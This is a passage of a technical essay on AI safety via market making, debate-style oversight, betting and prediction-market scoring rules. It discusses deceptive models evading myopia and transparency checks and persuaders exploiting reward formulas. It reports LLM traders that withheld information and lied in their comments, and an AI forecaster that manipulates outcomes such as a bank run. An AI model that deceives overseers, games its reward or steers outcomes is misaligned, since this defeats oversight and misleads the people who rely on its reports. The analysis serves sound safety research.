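Rewarding each round separately gives Adv no reason to plan ahead, but the trained model may still do so. *AI safety via market making* adds a term to each model's loss that depends on an overseer's check for myopia. The overseer would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, and M would help check both models. Hubinger thinks this is easier than the corresponding check in debate. A debater may plan within one debate but not across several, so the overseer has to find out how far ahead it plans. Adv should not plan beyond a single step, so any sign of longer planning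 is enough to fail it.

Relying on M to help oversee itself is a weakness. If M has become deceptive, its assessment of its own honesty is little evidence, and the transparency tools have to detect the deception without its help. M also needs to be myopic, because its forecasts could influence the human and become partly self-fulfilling.

### Rebuttals and cross-examination

M's forecast can also be stable and wrong. If people find an argument for a false claim more convincing than any possible rebuttal, M should learn to forecast that they will believe the claim. Hubinger acknowledges that this could happen, as it could in debate. Another commenter described a more drastic case, in which Adv's first argument persuades the human not to read the rest of the transcript, so no rebuttal can have any effect.

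Hubinger's main defence is cross-examination. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the version of Adv that wrote it. In the next round, Adv can question this copy, look for contradictions in its answers, or inspect its internal workings for signs that it was lying. If Adv exposes a lie, the human should disregard it and M's forecast should swing back, which earns Adv a large reward. Once M has learned that lies are always exposed, a new lie no longer moves the forecast, so Adv gets no reward for telling it.

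This should work best on deliberate lies, because the saved copy contains evidence of the deception. It offers less protection against arguments that Adv gets wrong, or that use true facts selectively and give a false impression.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which human and AI judges were less accurate when they heard a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than when they heard two debaters. With human advisers, many of the errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Hearing an opposing argument therefore seems to help. In market making, M hears one only if Adv argues against its own earlier arguments, which it does when M's forecast does not already account for the reversal.

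### Shah's coins

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the coin example from the discussion of splitting in the comments on *AI safety via market making*, where he used it to question whether the two models would ever converge. His example has 1,000 coins and ten rounds. Both models can see every coin, but the human sees only the coins Adv reveals, one per round. The human again counts each unseen coin as half a head, so the estimated number of heads starts at 500 and moves by 0.5 with each revealed coin.

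If Adv picks the coins at random, M can't predict which will come next. When about half the coins are heads, M's forecast moves by almost as much as the human's estimate, so Adv earns about 0.5 per round and 5 in total. If Adv revealed the coins in a fixed order, M could learn the order and forecast the human's final estimate in the first round. Adv would then earn nothing, so its whole reward from picking at random comes from the randomness it added.

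Shah thought the problem might remain even with enough rounds to reveal every coin. In the intended outcome, M gives the right answer immediately and Adv gets no reward. Adv could get more by revealing a random coin with some probability and otherwise revealing nothing. M could then never predict with certainty what the human would see, so its forecast would keep changing.

Hubinger called this strategy highly non-myopic. A myopic Adv, in his sense, takes M as it is and chooses the best action for the present round, ignoring how its own habits shaped what M learned to expect. Shah asked how to train such a model. Hubinger suggested starting with a method that rewards each round separately and then adding the checks for myopia, though he said it was unknown whether this would work. Shah guessed that M would not learn to report the truth in the coin example even with unlimited data.

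A coin toss can test Hubinger's reply. Suppose the coin landed heads, only one round is left, and M expects Adv to reveal the result. M then forecasts that the human will give heads a probability of 1. Revealing the result earns Adv no reward, but silence leaves the human's probability at 0.5 and earns Adv 0.5. An Adv that treats M as fixed and cares only about this round will therefore stay silent. If M learns to expect silence, it forecasts 0.5, and revealing the result then earns 0.5. The two models are in equilibrium only when Adv reveals the result half the time. M then forecasts 0.75, and Adv earns 0.25 whether it reveals the result or stays silent. Hubinger's definition of myopia therefore doesn't rule out random silence.

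Rewarding Adv by squared distance wouldn't help, because the two moves would still bring equal rewards only when Adv reveals the coin half the time. Squared distance removes the average gain from splitting evidence, but not the gain from keeping M uncertain.

More rounds help. The same reasoning applies in every round until Adv reveals the coin, so the chance that it stays hidden halves with each round. M's first forecast is 0.875 with two rounds and 0.9995 with ten. Random silence therefore does little harm when there are many more rounds than facts to reveal. But with 1,000 coins and ten rounds, the human's final estimate must lie between 495 and 505 even if 600 of the coins are heads, so an M that forecasts the human perfectly will still be wrong about the number of heads by at least 95.

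Shah also described a case in which extra rounds might not help. Suppose the question is the sum of 100 numbers, which is about 1,000. Adv says that it sampled two at random and got 20 and 30, so the total must be about 2,500, when in fact it picked two of the largest. If Adv can find an argument like this against every answer, including the right one, the human may never settle on an answer. Hubinger replied that Adv would gain nothing in the long run from an argument that a later one could undo. Shah answered that this holds only if the transcript has room for the later argument. Otherwise, M can only average over the beliefs the human might end up with. If the human is equally likely to finish at 20% or 80%, M forecasts 50%, which matches neither outcome.

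### Circular arguments

Shah pointed out that market making needs much longer transcripts than debate for some questions. Suppose the human can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a list of 1,000 numbers. In a debate, a model that gives a wrong total also has to give a total for each half of the list. Its opponent can pick the half that contains the error and keep halving, reaching a sum the human can check after about ten steps. In market making, the human has no reason to trust Adv's totals for the halves, so Adv has to go through the whole list.

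Hubinger's answer was to let Adv cite M's own forecasts. Adv could argue that M gives x as the sum of the first half of a list and y as the sum of the second, and the human would only have to add x and y. If M is right about short lists, this makes it right about longer ones.

The human then trusts M on questions the human cannot check, and Shah objected that the citations might be circular. Adv could support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing M's forecast that 2 + 5 = 8, and support that forecast by citing "8 − 5 = 2". In a debate, the opponent could point out a short circle like this. Another commenter expected M to learn easy cases first and then build on them. Shah agreed that this might work for arithmetic, but for many questions it isn't clear what the simpler case would be. Hubinger maintained that the human could in principle require every argument to rest on simpler claims, and said he would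 like to see experiments.

### Prompted agents and trained persuaders

The first implementations used the loop without training either model. Holmes's 2024 course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that openly available language models could play both parts, but left out the reinforcement learning.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test on 16 models from the GPT, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In each run, the same model played both the forecaster and Adv, whom they call the trader. The forecaster gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. The trader wrote one sentence to raise or lower that probability as far as possible, and the forecaster tried again. A run ended after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three lay within 0.2 of each other. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions,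 CommonsenseQA 2.0, and three collections of moral judgments. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the forecaster's first answer to its last:

| Test | GPT models | Qwen3 models | Llama 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| ETHICS, common sense | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
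| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | 10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, including eight of the ten with OpenAI's two open-weight models. The Llama gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from the 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points. Gho and colleagues report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, although debate produced larger gains over its own starting point in some configurations.

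These results provide little evidence about the reward, because none of the agents were trained on it. The trader was prompted to move the forecast but received no reward for doing so. Its prompt also prohibited making up information, the behaviour that cross-examination is supposed to deter. The forecaster was answering the question instead of predicting a human's final opinion, and no human judged the arguments. The improvement is measured against the forecaster's first answer, so some of it may come from having several attempts. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and did not test deceptive agents.

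Other researchers have trained a persuader on belief change, but without Hubinger's forecaster. Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, trained models with 3 billion parameters to talk a second language model into accepting a given claim. After each turn, the second model rated its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score S between 0 and 1. The reward for a turn that changes the score from S to S′ is

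(S′ − S) / (1 − S) if the score rises

(S′ − S) / S if the score falls

A persuader that planned over the whole conversation could exploit this formula. Raising the score from 0.75 to 1 gains 1, and letting it fall back to 0.75 loses only 0.25, so each rise and fall would gain 0.75 overall. But Han and colleagues trained every turn as a separate task, which gives the persuader no credit for what happens later. They did this because training on whole conversations was difficult, not as a safety measure. Their method matches the first part of Hubinger's remedy, rewarding each step separately, but lacks his checks on whether the trained model plans ahead.

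Across three listener models and three sets of controversial claims, a small Llama model raised average agreement by 12.4 points before training and 21.8 after. Adding a component that predicts the listener's objections brought this to 24.4, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o. The gains from training on the same reward did not always carry over to new listeners. A small Qwen model improved from 8.4 points to 14.7 against the listener it trained with, but fell from 21.5 to 16.2 against Microsoft's Phi-4. Part of what it learned was apparently specific to the listener it trained with. With the extra component, it scored 22.0 against Phi-4, about the same as before training.

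Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, rewarded a small model according to the listener's stance after its message, relative to a baseline calculated from the listener's prior. The trained model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to other listeners. In both studies, the persuader argued a fixed side, and the reward did not depend on whether the claim was true. Both studies show that rewarding belief change produces better persuaders. No published experiment seems to train M and Adv together on Hubinger's losses, so it remains unknown whether M would learn to avoid being misled by such a persuader.

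### Betting on the judge's conclusion

Christiano has also described a method in which the parties bet on a judge's future opinion. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a question and Judy would need a long time to decide who is right. Each can bet $100 that Judy will side with them after hearing the arguments. If one of them refuses, Judy can treat the question as settled without listening to either.

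Judy can use the odds to measure how much Alice and Bob disagree. If both believe they have at least a two-thirds chance of convincing her, each should be willing to risk $100 to win $50. Judy accepts both bets, collects $100 from the loser, pays the winner $50 and keeps the other $50. She can raise the stakes until either Alice and Bob agree on the odds or her profit makes up for the time she spends hearing them. Small bets are less informative, because someone who badly wants to influence Judy may accept poor odds to do so.

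The same method can settle the smaller claims within an argument. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob are experts on the number of trees in North America, and Judy knows nothing about it. If Bob lies about the total, Alice can ask for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, then for smaller and smaller regions, until they disagree about a single hill. At each stage Bob has to bet on his lie or give it up. Christiano suggests betting with points that represent minutes of Judy's attention, and keeping each bet small enough that luck in a single bet doesn't decide the whole argument. With 100 similar claims, each stake should be at most about a tenth of all the points.

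In both schemes, a judge's later belief determines the payments, but each bet pays once, on the judge's conclusion, rather than for each shift in belief. Alice therefore gains nothing by splitting her evidence or by changing Judy's mind and changing it back. She also can't keep Judy uncertain by staying silent at random, because Bob will present any missing evidence that helps his side. She does gain by misleading Judy after placing a bet, but Bob has the opposite interest and can answer her. If Bob has no convincing answer and both of them know it, he will refuse the bet, and Judy will accept Alice's false claim without hearing the argument for it.

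## Market scoring rules, withholding and bluffing

Hubinger's and Christiano's schemes both base the payment on a human's opinion, which can be wrong. If the outcome will eventually be known, a sponsor can let agents bet on it instead. In a market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003, agents take turns revising a shared forecast, and each earns or loses money depending on whether its revision moved the forecast closer to the actual outcome. The predictor here is the shared forecast, which is also the market price. A trader who leaves false information in the price can expect to lose money. But a trader who can return before the market closes may profit by hiding information for a while, or by misleading the others and then correcting the price.

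### How the market pays its traders

The sponsor opens the market with a forecast, and any trader may replace the current forecast r with a new one, r′. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of r′ and pays the score of r. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, study the version that uses the logarithmic rule, with a number b that sets the size of the payments. If outcome i happens, the trader's profit is

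profit = b ln r′ᵢ − b ln rᵢ = b ln(r′ᵢ / rᵢ)

Suppose b is $100 and Alice raises the probability of an event from 48% to 60%. She gains $22.31 if the event happens and loses $26.24 if it doesn't. Many markets offer the same bet as shares that pay $1 each if the event happens. Alice would pay $26.24 for 48.55 shares, and the price would rise as she bought until it reached 60 cents.

If Alice believes her own forecast, she expects to earn

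expected profit = b Σ r′ᵢ ln(r′ᵢ / rᵢ)

This is b times the information gain, or $2.89 in the example. The score Alice pays for the old forecast doesn't depend on what she does, so she maximises her expected profit by maximising the expected score of the new one. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, a trader making her only or last trade does best to move the price exactly to her own belief.

When the payments are added up, the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts. If outcome i happens, the cost is b ln(final probability of i / opening probability of i). The final probability can't exceed 1, so a sponsor who opens with equal probabilities for n outcomes loses at most b ln n, however many people trade. For a yes-or-no question with b = $100, the limit is $69.31.

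Without this subsidy there might be no trade. Chen and colleagues cite the no-trade theorems, which concern rational, risk-neutral traders who share a prior and can profit only at each other's expense. These traders can infer from an offer that the person making it knows something, which is a reason to refuse. Hanson's sponsor is always willing to take the other side of a trade and expects to lose money doing so.

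Some other subsidised markets do not guarantee honesty even from people who trade only once. *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (Chen, Reeves and colleagues, 2007) examines a market in which the winners share all the money wagered, so the value of a share depends on later bets. Traders who expect better-informed people to follow them may reveal only part of what they know, or not trade at all. Hanson's rule avoids this problem because later trades cannot change what an earlier one earns.

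### Two bits

Suppose that Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, and the market closes. Each privately holds a bit that is 1 with probability 0.6, independently of the other's, and the event happens if the bits differ. Its probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is the opening price. Let b = 1, so that profits are in nats.

If Alice's bit is 1, the event happens only if Bob's is 0, so her belief is 40%. If her bit is 0, her belief is 60%. Moving the price from 48% to her belief earns her 0.013 nats on average in the first case and 0.029 in the second, for an overall average of 0.019. Bob can then work out her bit from the price. Since he now knows both bits, he knows whether the event will happen and moves the price to 0% or 100%. His average profit is 0.673 nats, and Alice has nothing left to correct.

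If Alice instead stays silent whatever her bit is, Bob learns nothing from her silence. He moves the price to 40% or 60%, which reveals his bit, and Alice moves it the rest of the way.

| Alice's plan | Alice's expected profit | Bob's expected profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade honestly at once | 0.019 | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| Stay silent, then correct Bob's price | 0.673 | 0.019 | 0.692 |

Alice earns about 35 times as much by staying silent at first. Either bit alone barely helps predict the event, but the two together determine it, so whoever reveals second collects nearly all the money. The sponsor pays the same amount and ends with the same correct price either way, but anyone who needs the forecast before Alice's last trade is worse off.

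The seller in Frankel and Kamenica's model was indifferent about timing because nobody else could sell related information to the same buyer. Timing matters to Alice because Bob is also in the market. Her plan does not rely on fooling him. Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are independent, as these bits are, Bob earns least when Alice says nothing, provided he correctly anticipates her strategy. He therefore expects at least 0.019 whatever she does, which leaves at most 0.673 for Alice.

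### Why some signals come out early

The two geologists from the peer-prediction example have the opposite incentive, since each wants to trade before the other. Each runs a separate test that is right 80% of the time, at a site with a 20% chance of oil. The first to trade expects to earn 0.126 nats. Once the first has revealed a result, the second expects to earn only 0.092 nats, because the second test partly repeats the first.

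Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, explain the difference with a short identity. Let W be the outcome and let A and B be the two signals. Write I(A; W) for the information that A is expected to give about W, and I(A; W | B) for the same quantity when B is already public. These are the expected profits from revealing A first and second. Then

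I(A; W) − I(A; W | B) = I(A; B) − I(A; B | W)

The right-hand side compares how much the signals reveal about each other before and after someone learns the outcome. If the geologists know whether there is oil, one test gives no further information about the other, because the tests' errors are independent. The last term is then zero, so the right-hand side can't be negative and revealing first earns at least as much as revealing second. Alice's and Bob's bits are independent at the start, so I(A; B) is zero. Once the outcome is known, either bit reveals the other, so the right-hand side is negative and revealing second earns more.

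Chen and colleagues call signals like the geologists' conditionally independent. They arise when the truth is already fixed and each trader sees noisy evidence of it. In their example, customers try to predict whether a manufacturer used good or poor materials, and each knows only whether their own purchase broke within a month. Signals like Alice's and Bob's are unconditionally independent, and tend to arise when the signals help produce the outcome. A market on who will win an election is roughly like this if the traders are voters who each know only their own vote.

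With conditionally independent signals, Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading at the first opportunity is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by changing strategy alone. It is also the only equilibrium if every possible signal leads to a different belief. In the proof, Alice's last trade always brings the price to the fully informed probability, which fixes the total profit. Alice therefore earns most when Bob earns least, and with these signals Bob earns least when she has already revealed everything. The result extends to any finite number of traders and turns.

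With unconditionally independent signals, honest trading is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once and every signal always adds some information. Chen and colleagues left open what traders would do instead. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) answered this in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* for markets with a fixed order of turns, under a slightly stronger condition on the signals. They found that traders wait to reveal their information in every equilibrium. If Alice has her last turn before Bob has his, and Bob before Carol, then Bob reveals nothing until Alice has finished and Carol reveals nothing until Bob has finished. Gao and colleagues suggest that traders who could choose when to trade would all hold back until the end. Waiting that long would leave the opening price unchanged for 97 turns in a market with three traders and 100 turns.

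Many real signals are dependent in both senses. Gao and colleagues study a three-turn market in which Alice has two possible signals. They show that in equilibrium she can only trade honestly, stay silent, or follow a mixed strategy in which she sometimes hides one signal by making the trade she would make with the other. They also give an example of signals dependent in both senses for which honest trading is an equilibrium.

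### When a bluff pays

If Alice stays silent, she gives up only the small profit she would have made on her first trade. Bluffing costs her more because she has to move the price away from her own belief and may not get the money back.

Bluffing lowers the geologists' expected profit. Suppose one has a positive test and puts the probability of oil at 50%, but trades as if the test were negative and moves the price to 6%. She loses 0.75 nats on average compared with trading honestly. The other geologist believes the false signal, combines it with his own test and trades. She then corrects the price and earns 0.59 on average. Overall she is 0.16 worse off, because the other geologist's test tends to move the price back towards the truth, and he keeps the profit from that move. If her test is negative and she trades as if it were positive, she ends up 0.15 worse off.

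With the two bits, Alice can make a large profit by bluffing if Bob trusts her. If she trades as if her bit were the opposite, Bob becomes certain of the wrong answer every time. Under the logarithmic rule, the profit from correcting a price of exactly 0 or 1 has no limit, and neither does Bob's loss. If the market keeps prices between 1% and 99%, Alice loses 0.06 nats on average by bluffing and earns 4.6 by correcting the price. Bob can't trust Alice completely under these conditions, so an equilibrium with bluffing must include both honest and false trades.

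Chen and colleagues work out such an equilibrium for a simpler event. Alice and Bob each see a coin toss, and the event is that both coins land heads. Alice must make her first trade either honestly or as if her coin had landed heads. With fair coins, she trades honestly two thirds of the time and otherwise trades as if she had heads, whatever she saw. When the price rises to 50%, Bob knows Alice might be bluffing, so if his coin landed heads, he raises the price only to 75% instead of 100%.

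This makes Alice indifferent between bluffing and honesty when she has tails. She then knows the event is impossible, so moving the price to 50% instead of zero lowers her score by ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Half the time, Bob has heads and moves the price to 75%, and she earns ln 4, or 1.386 nats, by bringing it down to zero. Her expected gain from this second move is 0.693 nats, which offsets the loss. If Bob trusted her any more, he would move the price above 75%, and she would bluff every time.

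The restriction matters because it rules out silence. Averaged over all possible tosses, Alice expects 0.216 nats from honest trading, 0.288 from the bluffing equilibrium and 0.347 from silence, if Bob correctly anticipates her strategy in each case. Bluffing earns more than honesty mainly because Bob can no longer make full use of her first trade. Silence has the same benefit without the losses from false trades. Similarly, by Gao and colleagues' theorem, a trader with a later turn withholds instead of bluffing when signals are independent and always informative.

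### Markets with no last trade

All these arguments rely on a final turn, when honesty is always best. Real markets often have no fixed order, and a trader may always be able to trade again. Chen and colleagues show that when signals are conditionally independent, trading honestly at the first opportunity is still an equilibrium, and is the only one that reveals all the traders' information in a finite number of trades.

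No equilibrium does so when signals are unconditionally independent and always informative. Suppose one did, and that Alice and then Bob made the last two informative trades. Both would have to trade honestly. But Alice could then do better by bluffing and trading again after Bob, so this can't be an equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues propose reducing the payments over time. After each round of trading, the sponsor multiplies all later profits and losses by a factor δ, which is less than 1. To see what this achieves, let D be the information gain that traders could still produce by moving the price to the fully informed probability, averaged over the possible signals. Before discounting, each trade earns on average exactly the amount by which it reduces D. If D stayed large for many rounds, most of the profit would still be waiting after δ had shrunk it to almost nothing, and at least one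 trader would have done better by trading honestly at the start. For two traders with independent signals, this gives

D after k rounds ≤ D at the start × (1 − C) / (1 − δᵏ)

Here C is the sum of what each trader would earn by trading honestly first, divided by the initial value of D. The same argument applies from any later round, so D falls exponentially towards zero in every equilibrium, unless the traders reach a point where neither could earn anything by trading first.

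For the two bits, the guarantee is very weak, because C is (0.019 + 0.019) / 0.692, or about 0.056. With δ = 0.9, the inequality gives no useful limit for the first 27 rounds, and applying it repeatedly guarantees that D has halved only after more than a thousand trades, though the traders may well move faster. But Alice's temptation to stay silent in the three-turn market hardly changes, since she still earns 0.9 × 0.673 = 0.61 by staying silent, compared with 0.019 for honesty. To make honesty more profitable, the sponsor would have to cut payments by more than 97% after the first round, which would also remove nearly all the reward for information that only becomes available later.

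### Substitutes and complements

Few real signals meet either version of the independence condition exactly. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) replaces it with a condition on the signals' value. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less the more a person already knows of the others, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, the sky and a barometer are substitutes, because checking one makes the other less useful. The temperature and the dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain very well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

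A trader may reveal only part of a signal, or a noisy version of it, so Chen and Waggoner define weak, moderate and strong versions of substitutes and complements. The weak version compares only whole signals. The moderate version also covers any fixed summary of a signal, such as whether a number is above ten, and the strong version adds summaries that include randomness. A signal's value here is the expected increase in the market's score, so the same two signals can be substitutes under one scoring rule and not under another.

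Their theorems hold for any strictly proper scoring rule. If the signals are strong substitutes in the strict sense, and honest trades let traders tell different signals apart, each trader reveals everything before the next newcomer's first turn in every equilibrium. If the signals aren't strong substitutes, some order of turns has no such equilibrium. Under the same conditions, strong complements produce the longest possible delay, where each trader reveals nothing until the previous trader has had their last turn. If the signals aren't strong complements, some order of turns has no equilibrium with full delay.

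Chen and Waggoner find that changing the scoring rule cannot, in general, turn complements into substitutes. With the two bits, switching from the logarithmic rule to the quadratic one only reduces the advantage of silence from 35 times to 25. Any other proper rule amounts to a weighted sum of Frankel and Kamenica's cut-off payments, so checking those is enough. The cut-off most favourable to early disclosure is 48%, where revealing second still earns 4.2 times as much as revealing first, so no proper rule can do better than that. If the bits are fair, the first one doesn't change the probability of the event, so no proper rule can pay anything for it.

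A single trader's information can be partly a substitute and partly a complement. Kong and Schoenebeck mention an earlier result of theirs in which this can be true of even one bit, so its owner would like to release some of it immediately and the rest at the end.

### Whether the price is right in the end

A sponsor who can wait may care only about the final price. In 2012 the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that a wide class of markets eventually reach the right price, even when traders delay or bluff. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) restates the theorem, which holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, any opening price and any equilibrium, as long as the event is separable.

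An event is separable if traders can never all agree on a price while the outcome is uncertain. More exactly, no set of prior beliefs can leave the outcome uncertain and also make every trader's estimate equal the same price, whatever signal each has seen. When an event is separable and the price is wrong, some trader always has a reason to trade, and this eventually moves the price to the truth.

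The two-bit event fails this test. If the bits are fair, Alice and Bob each give the event a 50% chance, whichever bit they hold. Neither can profit by moving the price, so it stays at 50% even though together they know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus. The definition covers every possible prior, so the event isn't separable even when each bit is 1 with probability 0.6. Ostrovsky's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for it. An event that happens exactly when both bits are 1 is separable.

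Kong and Schoenebeck show that false consensus can't occur when signals are conditionally independent, because the signals' separate values then add up to at least their combined value. If each of n traders could expect to earn at most ε by revealing the rest of their information, everything still hidden is worth at most nε. A quiet market is therefore good evidence that the price already reflects what the traders know, although when signals are complements, it may mean only that traders are waiting to reveal their information.

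Ostrovsky's theorem describes what happens in an equilibrium, but it does not prove that one exists or establish how long convergence takes. It also assumes that traders have precise beliefs. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show that markets on separable events can fail to aggregate information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. The uninformed opening price can then affect how much information the market collects. They confirmed this in an experiment with prediction markets.

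### People and language models as traders

In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) tested these predictions in the laboratory. They varied whether signals were conditionally or unconditionally independent, and whether traders took turns in a fixed order that everyone knew. They found that markets with a fixed order were more accurate. According to a summary by Gao and colleagues, people in the fixed-order markets behaved as Chen and colleagues had predicted. To profit from waiting, traders have to work out what others know and when they will reveal it, which is presumably easier when everyone knows whose turn comes next.

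Experiments with language models as traders have mostly measured how accurate the price becomes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran markets with ten agents under the logarithmic rule and found that the agents tended to be all correct or all wrong, far more often than independent forecasters would be. A fixed formula turned each agent's stated confidence into a bet, so the agents could not withhold information by trading differently.

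Galanis gave the models that choice. Three traders took turns over three, six or nine rounds. Each started with £1,000, and the market was logarithmic with b set to £100. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's profits would exceed a million, depended on three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Some prompts told the models to maximise their payoff from the current round alone, and others to maximise the total over all rounds and consider how their trades would affect the others' beliefs. In half of the configurations, the traders could also post public comments. Two waves in January 2026 used eight models in 3,500 markets, and a third in April used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 576 more.

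In the easiest version, each of the three traders held one bit, and the answer was yes if at least two of the bits were 1. Averaged over all possible bits, a trader's bit was worth about £13 at the start and £35 once the other two were public. So if the others traded honestly, a first trader with a second turn could in theory earn more by staying silent in the opening round.

There is little sign that the models did this. In the easier versions, the more capable January models kept prices close to the path that honest traders would produce. Telling the models to plan ahead had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final price, although Galanis notes that the design could have missed a small one. Because all the events were separable, Ostrovsky's theorem predicts no effect on final accuracy even if the models planned ahead, so this result alone can't show whether they followed the instruction.

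Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public comment disclosed the trader's bit, avoided it or lied about it. Traders concealed the most in the first round and disclosed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9. The models seem to have reacted to the round numbers mentioned in the prompt instead of working out when their own information would lose its value. In a nine-round market, the third trader should keep quiet in round 6 because it still has a turn left. The first and second traders can disclose their bits without losing anything after their last trades, in rounds 7 and 8, yet they were no more open then.

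The largest failures came from not understanding what other traders' actions implied. In the hardest version, each trader saw the other two traders' bits but not their own, and the answer was yes if exactly two of the three were 1. All three were 1. An honest first trader sees two 1s, can't tell the answer, and sets the price at 50%. The others can infer that the first trader didn't see two 0s, since the answer would then have been no. The second trader also leaves the price at 50%. If the third bit were 0, the second trader would now know the answer and move the price, so the third trader can infer from the unchanged price that their own bit is 1. The third trader also sees two 1s, so they should move the price to zero.

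The table gives the share of markets that ended within 10 points of the right answer:

| Version | All January teams | April models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the April models were confidently wrong less often, in 10% of markets compared with 30%. But two thirds of their markets ended near 50%. Traders who hide what they know could produce the same price, so a sponsor who saw only the price could not tell whether the traders were withholding information or didn't have it.

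Before the second January wave, Galanis told the models what the first had shown, including that public comments did not affect accuracy. Prices did not become more accurate, but the models withheld more information and lied more in their comments.

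## Agents who can change the outcome or profit from a wrong price

A market scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if a trader cannot affect the outcome and gains nothing from the price beyond trading profits. Suppose a company runs a market on whether a product will launch on time and lets its engineers trade. Any of them could delay the launch and bet on the delay. A supplier who wants the company to keep ordering parts might also buy shares in an on-time launch to make it look on schedule, and accept a loss on the trade.

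### Moving the outcome away from the price

Suppose the price of an event is p, and one trader can secretly set its true probability to any value q at no cost, then move the price to q. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects to earn b times the information gain, as an honest trader would, but she gets to choose q. Her expected profit is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction, so she does best to make the event certain or impossible. The same is true under every strictly proper rule, as it was for the share trader in *AI safety via market making*.

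If b is $100 and the price is 20%, she earns $22.31 by preventing the event and $160.94 by making it happen. She therefore brings about the outcome traders thought unlikely. If the market opened at 50%, the sponsor pays $69.31 of her profit. The traders who lowered the price to 20% lose the other $91.63, although their forecast was right until she intervened.

Traders who know about her power will stop making such forecasts, because she would make the event happen if the price were below 50% and prevent it if the price were above 50%. She is indifferent between the outcomes only at exactly 50%. Even then she earns $69.31, the most the sponsor can lose, and the price carries no information until she trades.

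### Making the world more predictable

A lone forecaster who earns a score for accuracy, with no earlier price to beat, has different incentives. The table compares the two kinds of payment for an agent who can set the true probability and then reports it honestly, again with b at $100:

| True probability the agent brings about | Profit from trading at a price of 20% | Expected score for accuracy alone |
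|---|---|---|
| 0% | $22.31 | $0 |
| 20% | $0 | −$50.04 |
| 50% | $22.31 | −$69.31 |
| 100% | $160.94 | $0 |

The lone forecaster expects to lose an amount proportional to the entropy of the outcome, so it wants the outcome to be certain and doesn't care which outcome that is. The trader, by contrast, would rather raise the event's probability from 20% to 50% than leave it unchanged.

A forecaster may have this kind of power simply because people react to its forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is r, the true probability of a run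 becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5 (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under Brier's quadratic rule, the expected deduction is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. But a forecast of 100% makes the true probability 94.6%, and the expected deduction is 0.054. The system therefore does best by announcing that a run is certain, which exaggerates the danger and helps cause the run.

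Even a weak influence on the outcome distorts the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 30% would be accurate, and every ten points the forecaster moves away from it shifts the true probability two points in the same direction. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's expected score is highest with a report of about 23%, which makes the true probability about 29%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with two outcomes and this rule, the error is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. Here the strength is 0.2 and the distance is about 27 points, so the limit is about 5 points, which is also the actual error.

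For questions with two possible answers, a sponsor can make the error as small as it likes by choosing another proper rule, but the stakes then become very uneven. Such a rule might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

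They also describe ways to make the forecaster settle on a fixed point. One is to train it to choose the best forecast while treating the true probability as given, and to repeat the training after people react. The starting point influences which fixed point it reaches. Another is to use a market in which each trader has too little weight to change the outcome much through the price, so she gains mainly by forecasting it correctly. Neither method guarantees a good outcome, since a 90% chance of a bank run is also a fixed point.

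When a forecast affects the outcome, there may be no honest forecast to report. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care when a patient's forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care lowers the risk from 90% to 20%. Any forecast above 70% is therefore too high, and any forecast of 70% or less is too low. The forecaster gets the best score by reporting exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care.

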